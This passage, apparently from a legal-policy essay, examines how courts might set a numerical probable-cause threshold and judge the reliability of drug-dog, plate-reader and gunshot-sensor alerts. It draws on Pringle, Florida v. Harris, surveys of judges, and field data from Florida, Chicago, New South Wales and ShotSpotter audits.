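Crespo points to cases in which even odds were not enough. In *Johnson v. United States* (1948), officers smelled burning opium outside a hotel room and arrested the woman who opened the door. The Court held that they lacked probable cause because they did not know she was alone when they knocked. In a 2011 case, the Court assumed that police who know only that a fleeing suspect ran into one of two apartments could not enter either one based on that 50% chance alone. It would be strange if a one-in-three chance justified arresting Pringle but a 50% chance did not justify entering an apartment. The decisions are easier to reconcile if the Court thought the men in the car were probably partners.

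Critics feared that police would use *Pringle* against larger groups. Tracy Maclin, a law professor who wrote a brief on Pringle's side, imagined an officer finding drugs under a couch pillow at a gathering of 20 friends, and asked "what's to prevent the police from arresting everyone in the house?" (quoted in *Justices' Ruling Sets Broad 'Probable Cause' Standard*, the Media Awareness Project's copy of a newspaper report). If the drugs had a single owner, each guest would have a 5% chance of being guilty. The Court did not say how large a group would be too large. At least one scholar would accept a low figure. Goldberg recounts Joseph Grano's argument that police who have narrowed the suspects in a crime to ten people have probable cause against each of them, because they started with nearly the whole population.

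For machine alerts, a lot depends on whether several people could be guilty at once. If software compares a thief's face with a database and returns three equally good candidates, at most one of them is the thief, so q is zero and each has at most a one-in-three chance of being the thief. *Pringle* would support arresting all three only if a one-in-three chance is enough without any possibility of shared guilt.

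### What judges say when someone asks them

In 1981 the law professor C.M.A. McCauliff sent a questionnaire to all federal judges, including retired ones, and published the results in *Burdens of Proof* (1982). She asked how much certainty, from 0% to 100%, each of nine legal phrases required. Of the 195 judges who completed the questionnaire, 166 gave a figure for probable cause.

| Certainty required | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
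|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of judges | 2 | 5 | 27 | 44 | 52 | 25 | 8 | 2 | 1 |

These answers average 45.8%, although McCauliff's summary gives 44.5%. The spread matters more than the average, because an alert that is right 35% of the time would satisfy the 34 judges who answered 30% or less, about one in five, but not the other 132.

Some of the variation is probably noise. The judges gave "reasonable cause" an average of 40.7%, about four points below "probable cause", although the Supreme Court treats the two phrases as equivalent. But noise of a few points cannot explain why 27 judges chose 30% and 25 chose 60%. Several judges refused to give percentages. One objected that a percentage is only the "multiplier", and that a judge does not know the "multiplicand".

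*Legal Standards By The Numbers* reports a later survey of state and federal trial judges, who gave nearly the same figure for probable cause as for preponderance of the evidence, the "more likely than not" standard of civil trials. It made no significant difference whether the judges were elected or appointed, heard criminal or civil cases, or had served for a long time. A page of research notes, *Legal standards of proof form a six-tier calibrated hierarchy* (2026), lists the results for 124 judges who answered between 2007 and 2012. Their average for probable cause was 49.7%, with a standard deviation of 16.6 points. For preponderance it was 54.4%, with a standard deviation of only 5.4 points.

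If the answers for probable cause followed a bell curve, a little under a fifth of the judges in the later survey would accept an alert that is right 35% of the time, about the same share as in 1981. The two surveys differed more on reasonable suspicion, the lower standard for a brief stop. McCauliff's judges put it at about 30% on average in 1981, and the later group put it at 42%. The alert would therefore have been enough for the average judge in 1981 to let an officer stop a driver, but not for the average judge in the later survey.

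Both surveys asked what words mean, and judges may behave differently when they have facts to judge. Crespo cites an experiment in which Jeffrey Rachlinski and colleagues gave judges a description of a case. The judges who found probable cause put the chance that the search would succeed at 65% on average, and the others put it at 46%. Some judges may have decided first and chosen a matching probability afterward, so the experiment does not establish an exact threshold. Still, the results offer little support for a search based on an alert that is right 35% of the time.

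People who apply for warrants also disagree about the number. Goldberg mentions a federal prosecutor who told a subordinate that probable cause meant 40%. Coleen Rowley, an FBI lawyer, wrote to the bureau's director in 2002 that the standard meant 51%, and complained that federal prosecutors regularly demanded much more.

### Measuring the devices and the officers

Goldberg accepts that a vague standard suits an officer who has to weigh many small observations. She objects to it when police "outsource their intuition" to a dog or a machine. In her example, a drug dog named Moose, training at a storage facility, alerted to a locker where the police had planted nothing. The police asked for a warrant based on the alert and the renter's earlier drug convictions. Whether they had probable cause depended mostly on how often Moose was right, which someone could have measured.

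Goldberg also shows how vagueness and deference together leave room for error. Suppose a magistrate thinks there is a 35% chance of finding evidence in a house, but accepts that a reasonable officer could put the chance at 60%. Nobody knows whether the magistrate should issue the warrant. If a warrant is issued, courts review it leniently, which leaves even more room for error. When a device has a good field record, she argues, reasonable officers have little left to disagree about, so judges have less reason to defer to them.

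She would set the threshold just under 50%. She reasons that judges already have a feel for evidence slightly above 50%, so they can also recognize evidence slightly below it. She also worries that announcing a number could weaken the standard, which is a reason to choose one near the top of the range that courts and scholars usually assume, roughly 40% to 51%. The law professor Ronald Bacigal prefers a band of 40% to 49%. An alert that is correct 35% of the time fails under either proposal.

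A little more evidence would make up the difference, however. Raising odds of 35 to 65 to even odds takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 65/35, or about 1.9. If flagged drivers with drugs are twice as likely as innocent flagged drivers to give contradictory accounts of their trip, a contradictory account raises the probability from 35% to 52%. This calculation holds only if the 35% does not already reflect such accounts.

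Some judges already compare a detector's accuracy with an unstated threshold. In 2011 a federal appeals court considered a dog that had been right 58% of the time. The judges said they hesitated to put a number on probable cause but, if pushed, would hold that 58% was enough. Other federal appeals courts have accepted 55% and 60%. Goldberg complains that such judges must have a minimum in mind but seldom disclose it. A magistrate can't tell from these rulings whether 35% would be enough.

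Max Minzner, another law professor, would measure the accuracy of officers as well as devices. As Goldberg describes the proposal, police would have to present their past success rates whenever they claimed probable cause, and a judge would give more weight to a record from similar searches. Some critics doubt that judges can handle statistics. Minzner answers that magistrates are well placed to learn because they rule on searches repeatedly, and that there is little evidence that judges estimate probabilities better without statistics.

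Under Minzner's proposal, the alert's 35% success rate would be one item in the evidence, and the magistrate could compare it with the results of ordinary police work. It falls just short of 38%, the bottom of Bambauer's range for drug warrants. A magistrate might reasonably want some supporting evidence, but would have trouble calling the alert far outside normal practice. One weakness of this comparison is that past success rates come from searches that judges allowed, and those judges may have required too little evidence.

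### What a percentage leaves out

Orin Kerr, a Fourth Amendment scholar, opposes putting a number on probable cause. In an example that Goldberg discusses, scientists find that 60% of Harvard dormitory rooms contain marijuana, and the police ask for a warrant to search one room. If probable cause meant a 50% chance, the judge would apparently have to issue the warrant. Kerr thinks the judge would be right to hesitate, because the police could easily have learned something about that particular room, and the lack of any such information in the affidavit may mean that they looked and found nothing.

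Kerr's point also applies to the plate scan. Suppose 350 of 1,000 flagged drivers have contraband, and officers can make a quick check, such as whether the driver's account of the trip fits toll records. If 80% of the guilty drivers and 20% of the innocent ones fail the check, then 70 guilty drivers and 520 innocent ones pass it. The chance that a driver who passes has contraband is therefore 70 in 590, or about 12%. But an officer who left out the check could truthfully tell the magistrate that the system is right 35% of the time.

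Kerr worries that a judge with a fixed threshold would compare 35% with it and stop there, while a judge without one would feel that something was missing. He also warns that people tend to estimate a probability from whatever data seem similar, so an official threshold might lead a judge to rely on a poorly matched statistic because it is available.

Goldberg replies that the dormitory study is only a statistic about a group, whereas a device's alert concerns a particular car or locker. That answer is incomplete, because an officer can leave out a reassuring check in either case. Her discussion of how specific a record must be offers a better reply. If the 35% came from searches in which the quick check had also found nothing suspicious, it already reflects the check and the magistrate can rely on it. If it came from a vendor's test, or from all flagged cars together, the magistrate needs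 to ask what else the officer learned. She adds that judges have bad intuitions as well as good ones, such as a belief that machines are almost never wrong, and that a number would help correct the bad ones.

The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because a judge could apply a threshold but first require the officer to explain what he checked. Kerr doubts that judges would do both, and an experiment like Rachlinski's could test whether they would.

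### One standard or several

Crespo would start from "more likely than not" and adjust it for certain types of case. His reasons for the starting point are mostly practical. A threshold of anything over 50% is easy to understand, and it reduces the decision to whether the judge believes the claim. He concedes that it may not strike exactly the right balance between privacy and public safety, and cites the economist and law professor Louis Kaplow, who thinks it would be pure coincidence if the best threshold were 50%.

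Judges cannot weigh every interest afresh in each case, so Crespo proposes five preset levels of certainty, with "more likely than not" in the middle. A judge could leave the middle level only if there were a special need beyond ordinary crime control and the interests of the state or the individual were unusually strong or weak. He reads existing law this way, treating reasonable suspicion as in effect a lower level of probable cause for stops that intrude less. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the Supreme Court let building inspectors get warrants without evidence that the particular building violated the code. Chief Justice John Roberts has argued that police may stop a car on an uncorroborated tip about drunk driving because the stop is brief and the danger immediate, even though such a tip might not be enough for other crimes.

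Under Crespo's scheme, a drug alert that is right 35% of the time would not justify searching the trunk, because catching drug couriers is ordinary crime control. It could justify a brief stop. If the same software were right 35% of the time about cars carrying bombs toward a stadium, he would have a strong reason to require a lower probability for a search.

Goldberg sees the appeal of varying the standard with the seriousness of the crime but mostly argues against it. A judge who already knows what the police found might lower the threshold after a serious crime and raise it after a minor one. A variable standard would also be easier to bend in response to current fears. She thinks that if the Supreme Court wants the threshold to vary, it should say so openly instead of insisting on a single standard while lower courts quietly adjust it.

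### What a search is worth

Economic reasoning gives another way to choose the threshold. Let B be the benefit of a search that finds evidence, and C the harm of searching an innocent person. If police search everyone the system flags, the average search produces a gain of PPV × B and a loss of (1 − PPV) × C. The gain is larger when

PPV > C/(B + C)

If the benefit of a successful search equals the harm of searching an innocent person, the threshold is 50%. If the benefit is twice the harm, the threshold is 33%, and if it is nine times the harm, 10%. An alert that is right 35% of the time is worth acting on when the benefit is at least 1.9 times the harm.

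The law professor Craig Lerner proposed a formula of this kind, which Goldberg sets out in full, with an extra multiplier on the harm of particularly stigmatizing searches. Crespo quotes a simpler version from the same article, in which the probability times the benefit must exceed the harm. The simpler version counts the harm of every search, including searches of the guilty, so it sets a higher threshold. If the benefit is twice the harm, the threshold is 50% instead of 33%. To choose between the two, a court would have to decide whether the privacy of guilty people counts.

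Someone would also have to measure B and C. B is the difference the search makes, so for drugs it would include the harm they would have done, minus any harm that remains because another seller takes over. It would exclude evidence the police would soon have obtained another way. C would include the delay, the fear, any damage, the humiliation of standing by the road while strangers go through one's luggage, and the risk that the encounter turns violent. An arrest might add a night in jail or a lost job. One could ask people how much they would need to be paid to accept such a search, but those who are rarely searched might give a much lower figure than those who are searched often.

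Suppose, hypothetically, that an innocent driver would accept a trunk search for $500. A 35% alert then justifies the search if a find is worth more than about $930. If the driver's home is searched instead, and the harm to an innocent family is $10,000, a find must be worth more than about $18,600. Nobody has figures like these that a court could rely on, and a magistrate could not work them out for each warrant. The formula is more useful for checking other proposals, because anyone who defends a threshold takes a position on the value of a find (B) and the harm of searching an innocent person (C). Defending a 10% threshold, for example, means claiming that one find is worth searching nine innocent people.

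### The number of innocent people searched

That last comparison holds for any PPV. For each find, police search this many innocent people:

(1 − PPV)/PPV

A search is worth making, under the cost formula, when this number is smaller than B/C.

| PPV | Innocent people searched per find | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | One owner among Maclin's 20 guests |
| 16% | 5.4 | The dog at a checkpoint where 2% of cars contain drugs |
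| 30% | 2.3 | A low reading of "fair probability" |
| 33% | 2 | *Pringle*, if only one man owned the drugs |
| 35% | 1.9 | The plate scan |
| 50% | 1 | "More likely than not", at the margin |

The number of innocent people searched for each successful search rises quickly at low thresholds. Raising the threshold from 35% to 50% spares fewer than one innocent person per successful search, while raising it from 5% to 16% spares more than 13. So it matters more to the public that courts identify systems that are nearly always wrong than that they settle whether the threshold is 40% or 51%.

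Police can search many innocent people even when a high share of their searches find evidence. Suppose detectives carry out 100 searches a year and find evidence in 30% of them, so they search 70 innocent people. The department then buys software whose alerts are right 60% of the time, and carries out 2,000 searches a year based on them. It now searches 800 innocent people a year, over 11 times as many, although each search is twice as likely to find evidence.

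Bambauer addresses this problem in the law review article *Hassle* (2015). She defines "hassle" as the chance that an innocent person will be stopped or searched, and argues that courts should limit it separately from assessing the chance that a given suspect is guilty. Detective work is slow, which used to keep hassle low, but algorithmic alerts, like drug dogs, remove that limit. In a city with 200,000 innocent drivers, the 800 searches amount to a hassle rate of 0.4% a year. If nearly all the alerts fall on 20,000 drivers in a few neighborhoods, the rate there is 4% a year, and about a third of those drivers would be searched at least once in ten years, assuming the searches fell on them at random.

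The harm of each innocent search probably rises with the number of searches. A driver whom the police have searched three times for nothing has more reason to resent the third search than the first, and a neighborhood that expects such searches may stop reporting crimes. If the harm stayed constant and each search were worth making, 2,000 searches a year that produce 1,200 finds would be better than 100 that produce 30, so the cost formula alone favors the software.

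A limit on the total number of innocent people searched would not replace a minimum positive predictive value, because a department could stay within the limit while making a few searches on almost worthless alerts. But it would reward accuracy. If a city allowed 130 searches of innocent people a year, police could make 200 searches with a system that is right 35% of the time, or 325 with one that is right 60% of the time. Courts are badly placed to enforce the limit because a judge ruling on one driver's motion to suppress usually knows nothing about the other drivers the software flagged. The police department has those records, and a city council or legislature could require it to publish them.

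## How a court decides that an alert is reliable: the drug-dog cases

The 35% in that example was an assumption, and a judge seldom has such a figure. The leading American case on how police can prove an alert reliable without one concerns a drug dog, a German shepherd named Aldo.

### Two alerts at one door handle

On June 24, 2006, Officer William Wheetley stopped Clayton Harris's truck in Liberty County, Florida, because its license plate had expired. Harris was shaking and breathing rapidly, and had an open can of beer in the cup holder. When Harris refused to allow a search, Wheetley walked his drug dog, Aldo, around the truck. The U.S. Supreme Court does not treat a sniff around the outside of a car during a traffic stop as a search, so Wheetley needed no evidence of drugs to do this. Aldo signaled at the driver's door handle that he smelled drugs, and Wheetley searched the truck mainly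 because of that alert.

Wheetley found none of the five drugs that Aldo had learned to detect. He did find 200 loose pseudoephedrine pills, 8,000 matches, hydrochloric acid and iodine crystals, all used to make methamphetamine. Harris admitted that he routinely made it at home. About two months later, while Harris was out on bail, Wheetley stopped him again for a broken brake light. Aldo alerted at the same handle, but Wheetley found nothing of interest.

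Harris asked the trial court to suppress the ingredients, arguing that Aldo was unreliable. Wheetley responded by describing Aldo's training. The dog had completed a 120-hour course with another handler, and his one-year certification from a private company called Drug Beat had expired before the stop. Wheetley and Aldo had since taken a 40-hour refresher course, and they practiced for four hours a week. The training logs showed that Aldo always found the hidden drugs and performed "satisfactorily", the higher of two possible grades. Wheetley kept incomplete records of Aldo's work on the road, writing down only the alerts that led to arrests.

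A dog can find every hidden drug and still alert on half of all clean cars. The word "satisfactorily" was the only indication in the logs of how often Aldo gave false alerts, and none of the courts had a false-positive rate for him.

The trial court upheld the search, but the Florida Supreme Court reversed in 2011. It required the state, in every case, to produce and explain the dog's training and certification records, and to produce evidence of the handler's experience and field records, including alerts after which police found nothing. The court worried that handlers might prompt their dogs and that dogs might react to the smell of drugs that were no longer there. Under its rule, an officer who didn't keep full field records could never establish probable cause from his dog's alert.

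### The rule in *Florida v. Harris*

In February 2013 the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed the Florida court in *Florida v. Harris*. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the Court, objected that a fixed checklist was the opposite of the totality-of-the-circumstances approach in *Gates*, and wondered how the Florida court would apply it to a rookie dog.

Under the Court's rule, a judge can presume that a dog's alert provides probable cause if a "bona fide organization" has certified the dog after testing it in a controlled setting. The same is true of an uncertified dog that has recently completed a training program that tested how well it finds drugs. The defendant can contest the presumption by cross-examining the officer or calling witnesses. He can argue that the program was too lax, that the dog or handler did badly in it, that the handler cued the dog to alert, or that the team was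 working in unfamiliar conditions. The team's record in the field "may sometimes be relevant". If the defendant does not contest the evidence of reliability, the judge should find probable cause. Otherwise the judge weighs the evidence and applies the usual test, which is whether a sensible person who knew all the facts would expect the search to turn up contraband or evidence of a crime.

Florida had asked for more than this. According to the ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae*, filed with associations of defense lawyers, the state wanted certification to be conclusive unless the certifying body was a sham. In its *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioner*, the Department of Justice similarly proposed that judges generally check only that the training program was genuine, and usually refuse defendants' requests for records of alerts that led to nothing. The Court gave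 defendants more room to argue, but that didn't help Harris because his lawyer had not challenged Aldo's training at the hearing, and the Court would not consider the challenge for the first time on appeal.

### Why Kagan preferred controlled tests

Kagan thought field records were poor evidence of a dog's reliability. If a dog misses drugs, the officer usually doesn't search the car, and nobody learns of the mistake. If a dog alerts and the officer finds nothing, the dog may still have been right, because the drugs were too well hidden, the amount was too small to find, or the smell remained after the drugs were gone. She thought Harris had probably left the smell of methamphetamine on his door handle. In a controlled test, by contrast, the examiner knows where the drugs are. She added that police departments have an incentive to use accurate dogs, because fruitless searches waste time and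 put officers at risk.

The point about missed drugs is true but has little bearing on probable cause. A dog's PPV can be calculated from a list of its alerts and the result of each search, without any information about the cars where the dog did not alert.

The argument from residual odor, that a dog may have correctly smelled drugs that are no longer there, is harder to answer. The Department of Justice calls an alert that leads to nothing "unconfirmed" rather than false. If a dog's alerts lead to drugs 58% of the time, it says, most or all of the other 42% could be correct responses to a smell. That is a fair assessment of the dog's sense of smell, but a search of the next car still has a 58% chance of finding drugs. The ACLU quoted an earlier Supreme Court decision that probable cause "looks to whether evidence will be found when the search is conducted". The government replied that the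 smell makes it likely that officers will find something else, such as packaging, cash or, as with Harris, ingredients, and that drug residue is itself evidence of a crime. If so, it makes sense to count those finds as successes in the field record.

Calling an alert "unconfirmed" when the search finds no drugs can also make a dog's accuracy impossible to challenge. *Canine Sniffs*, a law review article by the defense lawyer Lammers, quotes a handler who testified that his dog never gave false positives and that the police were "just unable to verify the alerts".

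Controlled tests also reveal only the mistakes that the examiner thinks to test for. Dogs often learn the smell of a by-product instead of the drug. In experiments that the ACLU cites, drug dogs alerted to methyl benzoate, a by-product in street cocaine that is also an ingredient of some perfumes, solvents and insecticides. They failed to alert to pharmaceutical cocaine, which contains very little of it. Such a dog would get a perfect score on a test in which the examiner hid street cocaine but no perfume. The government disputes one common version of this concern, citing research that found that properly trained dogs do not alert to ordinary banknotes, many of which carry traces of cocaine.

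Test results also vary widely. Justice David Souter, in a passage that Police1 (2011) reprints, noted that dogs in artificial tests gave false positives between 12.5% and 60% of the time. If those are shares of clean items and the dogs never miss drugs, an alert has a likelihood ratio of 8 at the lower rate and 1.7 at the higher rate. For an alert to be right half the time, about 11% of the cars sniffed would have to contain drugs at the lower rate, and about 38% at the higher rate.

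A controlled test cannot show how many cars on a given road contain drugs, because the examiner decides how many of the test cars do. So a dog's certification can show that its alert is strong evidence without showing that the evidence is strong enough to justify a search, as with the dog at the random checkpoint.

### Records from the road

Florida state police once ran a very similar checkpoint. Over two days they stopped about 1,330 vehicles at roadblocks and had a dog sniff the outside of each. If the dog alerted, a second dog checked the vehicle, and officers searched only if both alerted. The ACLU cites a 1995 federal appeals decision for its figures of 28 alerts and one drug arrest, which it describes as a false-alert rate of about 96%.

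The same figures show that the dogs were accurate. If only one vehicle contained drugs, the dogs wrongly flagged 27 of about 1,329 clean ones, or 2%. If they also missed no drugs, the likelihood ratio of a double alert was about 49, more than five times that of the dog in the earlier example. Officers may have found drugs in other vehicles in amounts too small for an arrest, which would make the dogs even more accurate. Nearly all the searches were fruitless because so few drivers had drugs.

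In ordinary traffic stops, officers choose which cars the dog will sniff, and the success rate is much higher. The Chicago Tribune's *Drug-sniffing Dogs In Traffic Stops Often Wrong* (2011) analyzed state data from 2007 through 2009 on stops by suburban police departments. Officers found drugs or paraphernalia after 44% of alerts. The McHenry County sheriff's department, which had the most alerts, found something in 32% of 103 searches, and Naperville police did in 47% of theirs.

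When the driver was Hispanic, the overall rate fell to 27%. The local figures come from very few searches (one success in eight in McHenry County, one in 12 in Naperville), but the overall gap is large. Officers may have called for a dog on weaker grounds when the driver was Hispanic, which would lower the base rate, or their suspicion may have influenced the dog. These explanations can't be told apart from the data, and either would mean more searches of innocent Hispanic drivers. The data are also incomplete, since the state gave departments no guidance on what counted as an alert, and neither the Chicago police nor the state police reported any searches based on one.

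Well-hidden drugs could explain part of the shortfall. If officers missed a fifth of the drugs present, the true figure would be 55% instead of 44%. Few people would believe that officers missed more than half of the drugs.

The Tribune also found that a stop with a false alert lasted nearly half an hour on average. That delay mainly burdens the driver, which weakens Kagan's argument that police have a strong incentive to avoid false alerts. An officer who wants to search a car after the driver has refused permission has some reason to welcome even a false alert.

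The largest body of evidence comes from Australia. The state of New South Wales allowed police to use dogs to screen people in public places, and required its ombudsman, an independent watchdog, to review the results for two years. The NSW Ombudsman's *Review of the Police Powers (Drug Detection Dogs) Act 2001* (2006) covers 470 operations in which 17 dogs made 10,211 alerts. Police carried out a search after nearly every alert and found drugs in 26% of the searches. Dogs alerted to at least 641 people more than once, and police searched one person six times.

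Every dog in the review went through the same training, and the police dog unit tested each one every three months. Yet the share of alerts that led to drugs ranged from 7% to 56% across individual dogs, so an officer could infer very little from accreditation about whether a particular dog's alert would lead to drugs. Some of the variation may reflect where the dogs worked. Alerts led to drugs 39% of the time at dance parties, 25% on public transport and 23% in bars and other licensed premises, and local rates ranged from 19% to 47%. Nobody recorded how many people the dogs had screened, so it is impossible to calculate a false-positive rate or tell how much of the difference came from the dogs.

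The police argued that the dogs were about 70% accurate, counting as correct the alerts to people who had no drugs on them but admitted some contact with drugs. The Ombudsman found that some of those admissions concerned drug use weeks, months or over a year earlier. Others came from people who had merely been near someone smoking cannabis, and the police themselves doubted that this could cause an alert. More important, smelling of a drug is not an offence. The Ombudsman concluded that an alert alone did not give police even reasonable suspicion, the standard for such a search in New South Wales.

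The success rate has changed little since. Over a later decade, almost 75% of searches that followed an alert found no illicit drugs, according to LiSTNR's *NSW Police Spend $46 Million On Sniffer Dogs*. Police in the state now have to ask further questions before searching, according to InDaily's *'Obscene' number of festival body searches due to drug-sniffing dog fail* (2023). A police spokeswoman still defended the dogs by counting admissions of recent contact with drugs along with finds.

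### What the handler believes

Lit and colleagues (2011), in *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes*, tested whether a handler's expectations affect the result of a dog's search. They had 18 teams of handlers and certified drug or explosives dogs search four rooms twice each, for a total of 144 searches. They told the handlers that each room might contain up to three target scents, and that a piece of paper in two of the rooms marked where a scent was. They also planted food or toys in two rooms to attract the dogs. No room contained any drugs or explosives, so every alert was wrong.

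The handlers reported 225 alerts, and only one team gave none. Rooms with and without a paper marker averaged about the same number of alerts, but in marked rooms the alerts clustered at the paper, and fewer searches ended without an alert. The paper, which could mean something only to the handlers, influenced where the alerts occurred more than the food and toys did. Three handlers later admitted overtly cueing their dogs at the marked spots.

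The experiment does not give a false-positive rate for traffic stops, because the researchers had led every handler to expect drugs. They also relied on the handlers to say when a dog had alerted, so some of the 225 reported alerts may have been misreadings of the dog. Handlers can misread dogs in traffic stops too. *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search*, a 2020 paper, warns that cueing a dog or calling an alert that it never gave can lead to an improper search. Some dogs alert in a way that only the handler can recognize, according to the New South Wales training manual.

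Handlers can make a dog less reliable by rewarding it for false alerts. Police told the New South Wales Ombudsman that handlers did not feed a dog when the person it had picked out turned out to have no drugs, but the Ombudsman's observers saw handlers feed their dogs after almost every alert.

Blind testing, in which the handler does not know where the drugs are, would expose most of these problems. The Department of Justice told the Supreme Court that handlers typically do not know the locations during evaluations. The ACLU replied by citing a law review article reporting that few agencies test so rigorously. Wheetley hid the drugs himself in Aldo's weekly practice.

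### Lex, who nearly always alerted

The difference between a dog's record and its value as evidence is clearest in *United States v. Bentley*, which a federal appeals court in Chicago decided in 2015. A police officer in Bloomington, Illinois, stopped Larry Bentley in October 2010 for drifting out of his lane. Bentley kept changing his story about where his girlfriend lived, and he had a spare tire on the back seat. He let officers search him, and they found $1,699, though he had admitted to only a couple of hundred. Meanwhile, a dog named Lex alerted on the car, and officers found nearly 15 kilograms of cocaine in a hidden compartment. Bentley received a 20-year sentence.

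The drug dog Lex alerted on 93% of the vehicles he sniffed, and 59.5% of those alerts were correct. At best, then, his alert raised the probability of drugs from about 55% to 59.5%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. At a checkpoint where 2% of cars carry drugs, an alert with that ratio would raise the probability to about 2.4%.

Chief Judge Wood was plainly uncomfortable. Lex's handler gave him a rubber hose stuffed with a sock every time he alerted in the field, which she called "a terrible way to promote accurate detection". The head of the institute that trained Lex did not like the 93% figure either, but he was reassured that officers used Lex only when they already suspected drugs.

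The court upheld the search anyway. *Harris* had given field records limited weight, and the trial judge had followed its procedure by hearing both sides' experts, then believed the government's. Appeals courts rarely overturn a trial judge's choice between experts. Bentley also conceded that no national standards existed for judging Lex's training. Wood reasoned that 59.5% was enough even without *Harris*, since her court had accepted 62% under the higher "more likely than not" standard and other federal courts had accepted 57% and 43%. She warned against a "race to the bottom" and said that poor training could lead courts to suppress evidence.

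The 59.5% figure measures how often searches like this one succeed, and on that basis the result is defensible, but it does not show that Lex contributed anything. The government had conceded that the police lacked probable cause without his alert, though Wood thought it might have done so too hastily. If the officers' own suspicions were right at least 55% of the time, they had little need for a dog. If their suspicions about Bentley fell short of probable cause, an alert with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 could not have made up much of the difference. In practice, the alert replaced an officer's judgment, which a court would have examined, with that of a certified dog.

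Lex's 59.5% and the 4% at the Florida roadblocks support Kagan's doubt that field records are a good measure of a dog's ability. The roadblock dogs were far better detectors than Lex but had a far worse record. That record does show, however, how rarely the searches of drivers at the roadblocks found drugs. A judge needs a controlled, blind test to know how much an alert proves, and field results from similar stops to know how likely a search is to succeed. Under *Harris*, a prosecutor can offer the test results, but the defendant has to find the field results, in records that the police may not have kept.

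### What carries over to software

Kagan's reasoning does not depend on the detector being a dog. If an officer searched a trunk because of a plate scan, the prosecutor could produce a certificate for the software and ask for the same presumption. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, wanted the Court to plan for such techniques. According to EPIC's *Florida v. Harris*, the group's brief stressed that police should establish the reliability of future detection methods through research and national standards, but the Court set no such standards.

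The Court also did not say what makes a certifying organization "bona fide". A private company certified Aldo, the institute that trained Lex wrote its own certification standards, and the New South Wales police accredited their own dogs. The closest equivalent for software is a vendor's test of its own product. Kagan's argument about incentives is weaker for software, because a vendor can profit from a system whose alerts lead to many fruitless searches if police departments keep paying for it. A judge would have good reason to ask for a test by someone with no stake in the sale.

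The choice of test data matters as much as who runs the test. Software that looks for smugglers could do very well on a set of known couriers and local commuters and then flag every traveling salesman, much as a dog trained on street cocaine may alert to perfume. The innocent people in the test have to include those the system is most likely to mistake for the guilty.

Recent research on dogs gives reason to doubt that test results carry over to new conditions, even when the target stays the same. *Canine Olfaction*, a 2021 review, describes an experiment in which dogs learned to detect potassium chlorate, an ingredient of some explosives. When the researchers presented four explosive mixtures containing it, 87% of the dogs missed at least one. Bunker, Calabrese and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explosive Detection Dog Performance in Sealed Parcel Searches*, found that explosives dogs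 were poor at detecting C4 and TNT in taped boxes until they had practiced on parcels. These failures to alert do not cause searches of innocent people, but they show that a detector's error rates can depend heavily on small differences from its training. The same could be true of plate-reading software that a vendor tested on one state's highways and sold in another.

Software has an advantage over dogs in consistency. In *Insights from the field*, a 2026 study of handlers' views on testing, one handler contrasts a dog with a gun, which fires the same way for anyone. A program is closer to the gun, because the same input and settings should normally produce the same score. But a police department may choose the threshold and which drivers to check, so a test result applies only to the settings the tester used.

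Changes after testing are a bigger problem with software than with dogs. Aldo's certificate lapsed after a year, and the Court accepted his later training in its place. A vendor can replace its model overnight, and the old test then describes a program that no police department is running. A detector can also become outdated because the law changes. After Washington State legalized cannabis in 2012, its state patrol stopped training new dogs to detect it but said that it could not retrain the old ones, according to an update to Erowid's *False Alerts* (2011). An older dog could then alert to cannabis that the driver possessed legally.

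Software can be retested much faster than a dog. By a common rule of thumb, showing that a false-positive rate is below 2% takes about 150 clean cases without a false alarm. That would take a dog and its handler a long time, but a vendor could rerun thousands of stored cases after every update. The program can also log every car it scans, including those it doesn't flag, whereas the New South Wales police never recorded everyone their dogs screened. If officers also recorded what each search found, a court could consider both test and field results for the version that produced the alert. Under *Harris* the defendant still has to obtain those records, and defendants have already had to fight for similar ones about face-matching software.

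## What gunshot, weapon, plate and file alerts are evidence of

When a drug dog alerts at a car door, the alert is evidence that the car contains drugs, which is what an officer must have reason to believe before searching it. Few machine alerts are such direct evidence of what the search requires, and police who want to search someone usually need to show something more. A gunshot sensor's alert is evidence that a bang was a gunshot, a weapon scanner's that an object is a weapon, a plate reader's that a plate is on a list, and a file scanner's that a file is a known illegal image.

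Suppose a sensor alert means there is a 50% chance that someone fired a shot. Officers find a man nearby, and if there was a shot, there is a 10% chance that he fired it. The chance that he fired a shot is

50% × 10% = 5%

A perfect sensor would raise that figure only to 10%. To raise it further, police need evidence that connects the man to the shot, which a microphone cannot provide. If they want to search him for the gun, they must also allow for the chance that he has already thrown it away.

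### Was it a gunshot?

ShotSpotter is a network of microphones that its maker, SoundThinking, operates for police in more than 170 American cities and towns. When several sensors pick up a bang, software estimates its location from the time and angle at which the sound reached each sensor. A company employee then listens to the recording to weed out fireworks and similar noises, and alerts the police if it sounds like gunfire. This review is meant to take less than a minute.

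*The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), by the city's Office of Inspector General, counted 50,176 alerts that sent officers out between January 2020 and May 2021. Officers recorded an outcome for 41,830 of them and found a probable gun crime in 4,556, which is 9.1% of all the alerts and 10.9% of those with an outcome. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* (2024) found that police confirmed 1,055 of 8,317 alerts as shootings, or 12.7%, in the eight months sampled. Any one of a gun, shell casings, video, a victim, a witness, an arrest or a 911 call about the shooting was enough to confirm an alert.

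These figures should not be treated as the PPV. SoundThinking's *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* rightly objects that police can fail to find evidence of a real shooting, because shooters pick up their casings and witnesses leave. In June 2023, New York officers confirmed 122 of 940 alerts, attributed 47 to something else, such as firecrackers, and could not settle the other 771. The share of alerts that were right could be anywhere from 13%, if none of the 771 were real shots, to 95%, if all were, and the New York data cannot narrow that range.

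SoundThinking also cites an analysis by a consulting firm, Edgeworth Analytics, that put false positives at 0.5%. Even counting only the alerts that officers positively ruled out, the rate in New York was 5%, ten times as high. Edgeworth relied on police departments to report errors, and an officer who finds nothing on an empty street has no error to report. The recording is itself evidence of gunfire, as SoundThinking argues, but it does not show a judge how often the employees who listen to such recordings are right. A blind test with recordings of known gunshots and fireworks would measure that.

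New York's contract gave the company little reason to avoid false alarms. It required a score of at least 90% on this measure:

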